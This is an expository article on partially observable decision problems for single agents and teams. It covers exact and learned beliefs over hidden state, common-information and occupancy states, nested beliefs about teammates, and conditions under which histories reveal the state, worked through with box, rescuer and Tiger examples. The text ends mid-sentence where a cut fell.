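# Learned beliefs about hidden state for decentralised agents, and their value when the state cannot be predicted

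## Hidden state, histories and beliefs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. Few agents observe everything that matters to their choices. A robot may recognise a corridor without knowing which floor it is on, and a card player sees only one hand and has to guess the others. Researchers call such environments partially observable, and the part of the situation that an agent cannot observe directly is the hidden state. The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, and update it as observations come in. A computer can calculate this belief exactly in small problems with known rules, but for larger problems engineers train a neural network to approximate it, and the approximation is a learned belief.

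It is not obvious whether a learned belief is worth having, because an agent's observations sometimes determine the hidden state almost completely and sometimes give no information about it. A network can go wrong in either case. Distinguishing the two cases requires a precise model of what the agent knows.

### One agent: the POMDP

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, described the general framework, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected the work that followed in operations research to artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of

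- a set $S$ of states, each a complete description of the environment at one moment;
- a set $A$ of actions and a set $O$ of observations;
- a transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- an observation model $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ once action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$;
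- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution $b_0$ over starting states.

"Markov" refers to an assumption built into $T$: the next state depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. Its history $h_t = (a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is everything it has done and observed so far. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and the agent aims to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The policy does not take the state as an input. In most problems the agent observes part of the state, so *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) splits the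 state into an observed part and a hidden part, and only the hidden part needs a belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Remembering everything also has a drawback, as a small example shows.

### Three boxes and an unreliable adviser

The example is a variant of a task that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built for their experiments in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*. One of three boxes holds a reward of 1 and the other two are empty. The agent can open a box, which ends the episode, or take a small penalty to ask an adviser where the reward is. Independently for each question, the adviser tells the truth with probability $\frac12$ and otherwise names one of the three boxes uniformly at random. The adviser therefore names the right box with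 probability $\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac13 = \frac23$, and each wrong box with probability $\frac16$.

Suppose the agent has five moves. When it chooses a move, it may have heard from zero to four answers, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 possible histories. It has four actions (ask, or open one of the three boxes), so there are $4^{121}$ deterministic policies, about $7 \times 10^{72}$.

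A belief shrinks the problem. Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the agent currently gives to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum in the numerator updates the old belief to account for the action's effect on the state. The factor $Z$ then weights each state by how likely it makes the new observation, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the exact belief if $T$, $Z$ and $b_0$ are all correct.

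Asking a question does not move the reward, so with the boxes only the weighting matters. The agent starts at $\frac13$ for each box. If the adviser names box 1, the products are $\frac13 \cdot \frac23 = \frac29$ for box 1 and $\frac13 \cdot \frac16 = \frac1{18}$ for each of the others. They sum to $\frac13$, and dividing by that gives $\frac23, \frac16, \frac16$. A second answer for box 1 gives $\frac49, \frac1{36}, \frac1{36}$ before rescaling and $\frac89, \frac1{18}, \frac1{18}$ after it. Other sequences work the same way:

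| Answers so far | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1, then 1 | 8/9 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| 1, then 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each time the adviser names a box, that box becomes four times as likely relative to the others, because $\frac23$ is four times $\frac16$. A box that the adviser has named $n$ times therefore has probability proportional to $4^n$, and the order of the answers doesn't matter. The 121 histories give 31 distinct beliefs.

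When the state changes, the transition sum also affects the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with a row of four squares, in which the third is the goal and the rest look identical. The agent starts on one of the other three, with equal probability. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If the agent moves east and does not observe the goal, its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45. After a second move east with the same observation, it is 0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736. The belief sharpens even though the observation is the same both times, because an agent that had started further west would probably have reached the goal by then.

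### Why the belief is enough for one agent

A statistic of the history is any function of it. A statistic is sufficient for choosing actions if an agent that keeps only the statistic can do as well as one that keeps the whole history. For a single agent, the exact belief is sufficient.

If two histories lead to the same belief $b$, the expected reward for an action $a$, $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$, is the same after both. The probability of each next observation depends only on $b$ and $a$, and the next belief depends only on $b$, $a$ and that observation. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so any plan is worth as much after one history as after the other. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write this as $\mathcal{Q}(h, a) = Q(b(h), a)$, meaning that the best achievable value of an action depends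 on the history only through the belief. Beliefs can therefore be treated as the states of a new, fully observable problem, the belief MDP, and any optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem.

In the last row of the table, the agent has paid for three answers that cancelled out, so it is poorer than an agent that never asked but faces the same decision.

An agent that kept only the most likely state would lose information it needs to choose its next move. Box 1 leads after one answer and also after two that agree, but the sensible next move differs. Suppose each question deducts 0.05 from the reward, the amount Wang and colleagues set. After one answer, the belief is $\frac23, \frac16, \frac16$, and opening box 1 wins two times in three. The agent could instead ask again, open box 1 if the answers agree, and otherwise ask a third time and open whichever box then leads.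 That plan wins with probability $\frac79$ and deducts a further 0.075 on average, so its expected reward is about 0.70, compared with 0.67 for opening box 1 immediately. After two answers that agree, the belief is $\frac89, \frac1{18}, \frac1{18}$, and box 1 stays ahead whatever the next answer is, so asking just one more question would reduce the reward without changing which box the agent opens.

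The exact belief is sufficient but not necessarily minimal. For example, if the boxes also changed colour at random behind a screen, the exact belief would include a distribution over colours that no decision needs.

### Irreducible uncertainty and estimation error

After one answer, an agent that opens the most likely box still finds it empty one time in three. This is irreducible uncertainty. It is part of the exact belief, and a better model of the same history cannot remove it, because the history does not record whether the adviser was answering at random. Asking again may reduce the uncertainty, but only by producing a longer history. If the adviser always answered at random, the exact belief would stay at $\frac13$ for each box forever, and a perfect belief model, the network that turns histories into beliefs, would output those probabilities.

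Suppose a network outputs 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 after one answer for box 1. The gap between these values and $\frac23, \frac16, \frac16$ is estimation error, which more data or a better network could close.

The two quantities add up in a standard measure of predictive quality, the logarithmic loss, which charges a forecaster $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. For a learned belief $q$ and an exact belief $b$, the expected loss is

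$$-\sum_s b(s) \log_2 q(s) = H(b) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q).$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of $b$, measures irreducible uncertainty. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures estimation error and is zero when $q = b$ and positive otherwise. For the overconfident network the terms are 1.25 and 0.57 bits, for a total loss of 1.82 bits. A network that ignored the adviser and always assigned probability $\frac13$ to each possibility would have a loss of only 1.58 bits, so the overconfident network's forecast is worse than the starting belief.

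An engineer watching a single episode cannot tell the two apart, since an empty box 1 is unsurprising under the exact belief. Over many episodes, the overconfident network is right only 67 per cent of the time when it assigns a probability of 95 per cent. It is therefore not calibrated, since a calibrated belief's probabilities match how often the events occur. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A network that always outputs $\frac13$ is perfectly calibrated, because each box holds the reward a third of the time, but it ignores the first answer and so still has an estimation error of a third of a bit after receiving it.

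Estimation error can also arise without a neural network. Kaelbling and colleagues can equate beliefs with true probabilities because they assume a correct model of the environment. An agent that applied Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumed that the adviser always told the truth would be certain of box 1 as soon as the adviser named it. If the adviser then named box 2, the update formula would divide zero by zero.

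### What a belief can add

A belief is a function of the history, so it cannot contain any information about the hidden state that the history lacks. This also holds for a belief model trained on the true states. Training changes the function, but the model's only input in use is still the history. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) describes the belief as holding the same information as the complete history in fewer dimensions. For the boxes, the belief needs only two numbers, since the third follows from them.

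A belief can make learning easier. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error from rewards, the adviser's answer leads to a reward only several moves later, and only if the agent then opens the right box. An untrained agent does not know how to use the answer, so asking seems to have a drawback and no benefit. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting the state gives a stronger training signal, because the answer immediately makes the reward's location more predictable. Gupta and colleagues note that an explicit belief also lets developers improve the sensors or the estimator without changing the policy, and lets investigators check whether the belief or the decision caused a failure.

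Most reinforcement learning does without explicit beliefs all the same. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the main reason: calculating one takes a transition model and an observation model, which a learning agent usually lacks. The common alternative is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory vector $m_t$ and updates it at each step from the previous memory, the last action and the new observation. Training adjusts the whole network to obtain more reward, and no part of it has to represent probabilities. (Engineers also call $m_t$ the network's "hidden state", an unlucky clash with the hidden state of the environment.)

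The memory update has the same form as the Bayes update, and in easy cases the two can be equivalent. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear recurrent memory can reproduce the logarithm of the exact belief, up to rescaling, when the environment's transitions are deterministic. The three-box example meets this condition because the reward stays in the same box. A memory that adds $\log 4$ to a box's score whenever the adviser names it therefore holds all the information in the exact belief.

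In practice, networks trained on reward alone also learn to encode the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues trained several recurrent designs on a maze in which the agent briefly sees a clue, walks a corridor 50 squares long and must then turn the correct way. They measured how much information the networks' memory carried about the exact belief. This information rose with the reward during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of it reached the best possible score. When the researchers added variables irrelevant to the task, the information about those variables fell. The comparison is therefore usually between a belief that training targets directly and one that has to emerge from reward, rather than between an agent with a belief and one without.

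Training a belief model directly on the hidden state requires at least temporary access to that state, which a simulator can provide. A true state that is available during training but not after deployment is called privileged state information. Belief models are one way to use it, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes two others. Policy distillation trains a policy that observes everything, then derives from it a policy that does not. Privileged value learning gives the true state only to the part of the system that estimates future reward. In the version that *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) builds on, the actor chooses actions from the history alone, while the critic, which scores those actions during training, also receives the privileged signals.

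### Several agents: the Dec-POMDP

The decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, extends the model to a team. It has a set of $n$ agents, and agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and observations $O_i$. The transition model and the reward depend on the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$, so the next state has probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and the whole team receives the single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. An observation model gives the probability of the joint observation, of which each agent receives only its own part. Agent $i$ therefore has a history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations, and a local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The joint policy is the product of the local ones:

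$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Each agent chooses its actions from its own history alone, which is called decentralised execution. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, one controller could choose all their actions, and the model would reduce to a POMDP. Without such sharing, planning is far harder. Two agents who each faced the 121 histories of the box problem would have $7 \times 10^{72}$ policies each, and so about $5 \times 10^{145}$ joint policies.

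Agents that act separately can still be trained together. In centralised training for decentralised execution, the most common arrangement, the learning algorithm may use information that the agents will lack when they act, including the true state and the other agents' policies, as long as each finished policy depends only on its own agent's history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to older work on planning for teams and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. In decentralised training, each agent learns from its own data, with no central learner. Teams have to train this way when there is no simulator or other joint training phase, and the agents will often have no true states on which to train a belief model.

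The sufficiency argument for a single agent does not carry over to a team. In a team, the outcome also depends on the teammates' actions, which depend on histories the agent cannot observe. Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, names the lack of a sufficient statistic during execution as a major obstacle to acting optimally.

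## What an agent in a team must hold beliefs about

In a team, an agent's best action can change even when its belief about the environment stays the same.

In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a victim is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. Two rescuers must each enter a door without talking to each other, guided only by a private signal that is right four times in five. The pair scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and −20 if they enter different doors.

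Suppose the first rescuer's signal points left, so the victim is on the left with probability 0.8. If the second rescuer follows their own signal, the left door has an expected score of −0.4 and the right door −13.6. If the second rescuer always enters the right door, the left door guarantees a split and a score of −20, while the right door has an expected score of −6. The first rescuer's best choice switches from left to right even though their belief about the victim is still 0.8.

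Garrido-Merchán also compares all sixteen pairs of decision rules (each rescuer can follow the signal, invert it, or always enter one particular door). With a penalty of −20 for splitting up, the rescuers do best by ignoring both signals and always meeting at the same door, which scores 0 on average. With a penalty of −2, they do best by following the signals and average 5.36, not far below the 6.0 that a planner who saw both signals would get. The signals are equally good in both cases, so a team that learns to ignore its observations may have learned the right thing.

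### Adding the teammate's history

To predict what a teammate will do, agent $i$ needs the teammate's policy $\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$ and some idea of its history. For two agents, the belief it needs is

$$b_i(s, h_j) = \Pr(s, h_j \mid h_i, \pi_j),$$

a joint distribution over the state and everything the teammate has done and observed. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, show that this distribution is sufficient for agent $i$ once the teammate's policy is fixed. It determines the expected reward of each action and, with the next action and observation, the next belief.

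After agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and observes $o_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_i'(s', h_j a_j o_j) \propto \sum_s b_i(s, h_j)\, \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, Z(o_i, o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j),$$

where $h_j a_j o_j$ is the teammate's history with its latest action and observation added. The single-agent formula has no factor like $\pi_j$. Agent $i$'s own policy does not appear, because the agent remembers what it did. If the teammate's policy changes, the exact belief can change too, even when the environment and agent $i$'s history are the same as before.

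The three boxes show how large the change can be. This time the adviser always tells the truth, but only agent A hears the answer. Agent B hears nothing and sees only A's first move, which takes A to one of the boxes. Suppose A goes to box 1. B started at $\frac13$ for each box, and Bayes' rule weights each box by the probability that A would have gone to box 1 if the reward were there:

| How A chooses its move | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
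|---|---|---|---|
| goes to the named box | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| goes to the named box half the time, otherwise to a random one | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| goes to a random box | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| goes to the next box along (from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B has seen the same thing in every row. When A follows the answer half the time, A plays the same role for B as the unreliable adviser did for the single agent, and the probabilities are the same.

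When A moves at random, B's uncertainty is irreducible, and no amount of training would get a network past $\frac13$. But unlike a belief over the boxes alone, B's belief over A's history includes the fact that A has heard the answer, so it may be worth waiting to see what A does next.

Estimation error arises when B is wrong about A's policy. Suppose B's network learned from a partner that always went to the named box, and now assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to the three boxes when A goes to box 1. Its expected loss with that partner is 0.03 bits. If only the partner changes, to one that moves at random, the expected loss rises to 4.44 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for a network that ignores A.

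Practical systems make the same assumption about partners. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learned belief search, a method for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own. The method trains a network to predict a player's hidden cards from the public record of play, then plans ahead using hands sampled from those predictions. The samples are reliable only if the partner still uses the policy that generated the training data.

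### How hard the planning problem is

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how separate histories affect the difficulty of planning when the model is known and there are fewer time steps than states. For one agent, planning is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. For two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Some problems in NEXP have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so planning for a team has none either. Planning for a single agent probably has none, but this has not been proved.

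The proof uses the puzzle of covering an $n \times n$ grid with square tiles, given rules about which tiles may be neighbours. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two positions in the grid at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile. The reward is 0 if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling, and −1 otherwise. For example, if the positions coincide, the tiles must match.

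Neither agent knows the other's position, so each must choose a tile that works with whatever the other may have seen. A controller who saw both positions would only need to find two tiles that fit each other. The agents can guarantee a reward of 0 only if both policies contain the same complete, valid tiling. Specifying a position takes about $2 \log_2 n$ bits, so a small Dec-POMDP can encode a very large grid.

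For three or more agents, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if their combined observations determine the state. Some restrictions help. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied teams whose members have independent transitions and observations, and found classes of problems with complexities ranging from NEXP down to P. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proves that when information follows a chain of command, the player at one end of the chain can act optimally on beliefs instead of histories.

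### Common information and occupancy states

In the example with A and B, B has no private information and A knows its own move, so A can calculate B's belief exactly. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) built a general method on facts that every agent knows. Each agent has a private memory, and all agents can read a shared memory. They imagine a coordinator who reads only the shared memory. Good actions depend on private information that the coordinator lacks, so instead of choosing actions directly, it gives each agent a prescription, which is a function from the agent's private information to an action.

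The coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial observations, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. Its belief is

$$\Pi_t(s, \mathbf{m}) = \Pr(s_t = s, \mathbf{m}_t = \mathbf{m} \mid c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the content of the shared memory and $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the private information of all the agents. The probability also depends on the prescriptions used so far. Nayyar and colleagues call $\Pi_t$ the common information state, and they prove that some optimal team policy uses only $\Pi_t$ and each agent's private information. The team doesn't need a real coordinator. Every agent can read the shared memory, so if they agreed on the coordinator's strategy beforehand, each can calculate $\Pi_t$ while acting and get the same result.

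In the box example, the coordinator chooses one of the 27 functions from A's three possible answers to A's three possible moves. Six of them assign a different move to each answer, so B learns the answer from the move. Three assign the same move to every answer, so B learns nothing. The other 18 reveal the answer one time in three and otherwise leave B with two equally likely answers. A's move also changes A's position, so the best function depends on the value of that change as well as on what B learns.

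The method can greatly reduce the number of strategies to compare. Nayyar and colleagues give an example in which two agents share one binary observation, have one private binary observation each, and each choose between two actions. There are 256 joint strategies, but the coordinator can treat the two values of the shared observation separately and compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in all. The reduction shrinks as private information grows. Garrido-Merchán counts about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ joint prescriptions at a single step for three agents with eight possible private observations and four actions each.

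If the agents share nothing, the coordinator has nothing to observe, but it still knows the starting distribution and the policies it has chosen. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, plan with the distribution

$$\eta_t(s, \mathbf{h}) = \Pr(s_t = s, \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h} \mid b_0, \pi_0, \dots, \pi_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ contains every agent's history and $\pi_k$ is the rule that the team uses at step $k$. They call this the occupancy state. It doesn't depend on what the agents actually observe, so each occupancy state follows with certainty from the last one and the team's next rule. That turns the Dec-POMDP into a deterministic problem with no hidden state, although its states are now distributions over an enormous set.

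For the two rescuers, the occupancy state after the signals has eight entries. The victim is on the left and both signals point left with probability 0.32. Each of the two mixed pairs of signals has probability 0.08 with the victim on the left, and a pair of wrong signals has probability 0.02. The entries for the right door mirror these. A rescuer whose signal points left can keep the four entries that agree with it and rescale them:

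| Victim | Other rescuer's signal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.64 |
| left | right | 0.16 |
| right | left | 0.04 |
| right | right | 0.16 |

Agent $i$ must hold a belief $b_i(s, h_j)$ over the hidden state $s$ and its teammate's history $h_j$. The occupancy state describes what the team could have experienced, and the agent gets its own belief by ruling out everything that its history contradicts.

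Oliehoek proposed closely related statistics for planning: a distribution over the agents' joint histories or, when the policies are deterministic, over states and joint observation histories. Different policies can lead to the same statistic, and then a planner needs to continue from only one of them. In a two-agent benchmark with a tiger behind one of two doors, Oliehoek found that 729 joint policies for the first two steps gave only 20 distinct statistics, and 4.78 million policies for three steps gave 4,520. In a firefighting benchmark, all 729 two-step policies gave different statistics.

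The three distributions differ in what they condition on, and therefore in what an agent can do with them while acting:

| | Distribution over | Conditions on | Who can calculate it while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own belief | state and teammates' histories | its history and the teammates' policies | that agent |
| Common information state | state and everyone's private information | the shared memory and the team's policies | every agent, with the same result |
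| Occupancy state | state and everyone's history | the starting distribution and the team's policies | anyone, even in advance, but it ignores what has happened since |

All three require the transition model, the observation model and the team's policies. A belief over the state and the teammates' histories is a sufficient statistic, but it is defined only once the teammates' policies are fixed. The planner is still choosing those policies, which is why Oliehoek can say that agents lack a sufficient statistic during execution.

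The belief is also usually large, because the number of possible teammate histories grows exponentially with time. In *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a recurrent network to compress each agent's private history into a fixed-size vector, and prove a bound on the resulting error in the value function. They don't compress the common information, because it is the private histories that make the problem intractable.

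Communication can also reduce what an agent must hold beliefs about. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models teams whose members are only sometimes in contact, such as aircraft and boats evacuating patients while their communications are unreliable. Agents in contact pool their histories, and the others use only their own. The paper gives an exact planning algorithm for full communication, no communication and the cases in between.

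Some learning methods leave the teammates' histories out of the belief. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025), each agent's network predicts only the state of the system, and the policy receives that prediction with the latest observation. The policy therefore lacks anything else the agent's history implies about what its teammates know. In the rescuers' problem, it would receive the 0.8 but not the table of four cases.

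### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent usually doesn't need to predict a teammate's whole history. Most decisions depend only on what the teammate has concluded from that history, so the agent could instead keep a belief about the teammate's belief. The teammate may be doing the same, which leads to beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. This regress becomes hard to avoid when the agent doesn't know its teammate's policy and has to work it out by assuming that the teammate reasons too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi formalised the idea in 2005 as the interactive POMDP, which treats the other agent's beliefs as part of the state.

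Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to hold such beliefs. They define them recursively:

$$B^0(i) = \Pr(s \mid h_i), \qquad B^l(i) = \Pr\big(B^{l-1}(j)_{j \neq i} \mid h_i\big) \quad \text{for } l \ge 1.$$

An agent's zeroth-order belief is the usual distribution over states. Its first-order belief is a distribution over the other agents' zeroth-order beliefs, and each higher order is a distribution over the other agents' beliefs one order below.

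A distribution over distributions is awkward for a network to output, so Moreno and colleagues represent a belief by $K$ states sampled from it, and a first-order belief by $K$ such collections. In training, agent $i$ has access to the true state and to agent $j$'s history. It runs its own belief network on $j$'s history to find what it would have believed in $j$'s place, and draws samples $b^{l-1}(j)$ from the result. It then learns to predict those samples from its own history. The losses are

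$$\mathcal{L}^0 = -\mathbb{E}\, \log p\big(s \mid \hat b^0(i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}^l = -\mathbb{E}\, \log p\big(b^{l-1}(j) \mid \hat b^l(i)\big),$$

where $\hat b^l(i)$ is the memory vector of a recurrent network that reads agent $i$'s history. Both are logarithmic losses. For $l \ge 1$ the loss is intractable in all but the simplest cases, and the researchers optimise a bound on it.

The targets come from agent $i$'s own network, so estimation error can spread from one order of belief to the next. If the network is overconfident about the state, its estimates of the other agents' beliefs will be overconfident in the same way. Moreno and colleagues describe their training as decentralised because it has no central critic, but it still requires other agents' histories and the true state. A team whose members each learn only from their own data wouldn't have these.

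The computation required is of order $(nK)^l$ for $n$ agents, $K$ samples and beliefs of order $l$. With two agents and ten samples, that is 20 at the first order, 400 at the second and 8,000 at the third. Setting $K = 1$ would reduce the computation, but it fails in a game designed to show why.

In a version of the Tiger game, player 1 faces two doors, one hiding a prize (reward 1) and the other a tiger (reward −5). Player 1 can open a door or listen. Each time player 1 listens, the tiger growls with probability $\frac12$, and a growl reveals which door to avoid. Player 2 can hear whether the tiger growled but not where the growl came from. Player 2 has to guess whether player 1 will open a door or listen again, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess.

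After a growl, player 1 is certain of the tiger's location. Player 2 doesn't know which door the tiger is behind, so to player 2 a single sample from player 1's belief is "left" half the time. After silence, player 1 considers both doors equally likely, and a single sample is also "left" half the time. A model that learns from one sample at a time therefore makes the same prediction in both cases. Ten samples from the same belief make the cases easy to tell apart, because all ten agree after a growl but only one time in 512 after silence.

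In the experiments, player 2 received only samples from its belief model as input and played with an optimal player 1. Agents trained with $K = 10$ solved the game, and agents trained with $K = 1$ failed badly. The outcome was the same in a version that required second-order beliefs, where a third player had to predict whether player 2 would commit to a guess. Moreno and colleagues plot the returns but don't report final values.

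The game is a good test of how to represent a nested belief, but weaker evidence that agents need one, because player 2 could have solved the two-player game from the growl alone if the policy had received it directly. The game also shows that an agent can act perfectly without being able to predict the state. Player 2's belief about the tiger stays at 50–50 throughout, and all the useful information is about what player 1 knows.

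The other experiment used Running with Scissors, a competitive version of rock-paper-scissors on a 15 by 23 grid. Two players collect rocks, papers and scissors for up to 1,000 steps, and each sees only a window of 4 by 4 squares. The score depends on what each has collected, so a player does best by working out what the opponent is gathering and collecting whatever beats it. The belief models predicted the players' inventories.

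Each type of agent trained in a pool with three specialists, which earned a bonus for collecting one favourite item, and three ordinary agents. Over six runs, agents with zeroth-order or first-order beliefs earned clearly more than an agent with the same architecture whose memory learned from reward alone. They also beat an agent that learned to predict its opponents' observations and actions, so what an agent learned to predict mattered. In a second set of eight runs, three agents with first-order beliefs competed with three that had only zeroth-order beliefs. The first-order agents earned more with $K = 10$ but did slightly worse with $K = 1$.

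These early results come from one small grid with antisymmetric payoffs, so one player's gain is the other's loss. They show that modelling an opponent's beliefs can help an agent against opponents that don't model its beliefs, but not that it helps a team. Second-order beliefs in larger games were left to future work.

### What followed

Later work has mostly kept the idea that agents should reason about one another's knowledge, but has looked for ways to do it with less computation. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) gave agents an extra reward during training for predicting other agents' beliefs. (They call these predictions second-order; in Moreno and colleagues' numbering they are first-order.) In their game, a team tries to stay near a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark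 it is. The team's average reward was 1.89 with no belief training and 2.21 when every agent learned to predict the hidden facts. It reached 2.76 when the team also had the extra reward, and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When the adversary had the extra reward instead, its average reward rose to −14.01. These averages cover five training runs in one simple environment, and the researchers call them preliminary.

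*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses nested training instead of nested beliefs to prepare a robot for partners that adapt to it. It first trains a set of partners to adapt to fixed, hand-designed policies, then freezes those partners and trains the robot to work with each of them without being told which one it has. A recurrent network summarises the robot's history without having to represent beliefs about beliefs. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked with three possible recipes, agents trained this way did better than earlier methods with unfamiliar adaptive partners and with 25 human participants.

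The order of training also addresses the problem in the last row of the table for A and B. Agents that learn together can settle on an arbitrary code, such as going to the next box along, which misleads anyone who hasn't learned it. Biswas and colleagues prove that their agents don't develop such codes if the starting policies contain none, each level trains against frozen partners, and some policy can work well with all of those partners.

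The main objection to explicit nesting is still the computation it requires. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, and proposes representing all the agents' beliefs about the world together as one point in a low-dimensional space. The model leaves out beliefs about beliefs and represents the agents' influence on one another by how the point moves.

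Language models can build nested beliefs when they need them, at least in stories. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models reconstruct what each character could have seen from the previous character's perspective. This method scored 100 per cent on Hi-ToM, which asks what one character thinks another believes. The models read a written account and didn't have to learn a belief by acting. A deeply nested question may also need less nesting than its wording suggests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) points out that a question's depth doesn't show how many layers of belief the story distinguishes, and cites psychology research in which performance on such questions dropped sharply once shortcuts were removed.

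## When a history reveals the hidden state

A belief about the hidden state can be only as precise as the agent's history allows. In some environments the last few observations determine the state, while in others even the complete history does not. Researchers have defined several conditions that distinguish these cases, mostly for a single agent. Some describe how much a history reveals about the state, and others describe how much of the history an agent has to keep.

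### Histories that settle the state

A photograph of a moving robot shows where it is but not how fast it is going, while two photographs taken a moment apart show both. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, generalise this example. They call an environment $k$-step decodable if some function $\phi$ recovers the state from the $k$ latest observations and the actions between them:

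$$s_t = \phi(o_{t-k+1}, a_{t-k+1}, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The learner isn't given $\phi$, but because nothing older than the window matters, it can treat each window as one large observable state and apply ordinary reinforcement learning. Engineers call this frame stacking.

The drawback is that the number of windows can reach $|O|^k |A|^{k-1}$. With ten possible observations, four actions and $k = 10$, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$. Efroni and colleagues give a better algorithm. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, but still grows with $|A|^k$, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable in some environments.

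The hard case is the combination lock described in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022). Only one action is right at each step, and a single wrong action moves the environment from a good track to a bad one for the rest of the episode. Both tracks produce the same observations until the last step, and only the good track gives a reward. With ten actions and a six-step code, there are a million possible codes, and the learner can only try them one at a time. But an agent that already knew the code could tell from its own actions which track it was on, so the lock is decodable from a window the length of the code, even though the observations don't reveal the track before the last step.

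Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, drop the limit on the window. Under their deterministic filter condition, the first observation settles the first state, and from then on

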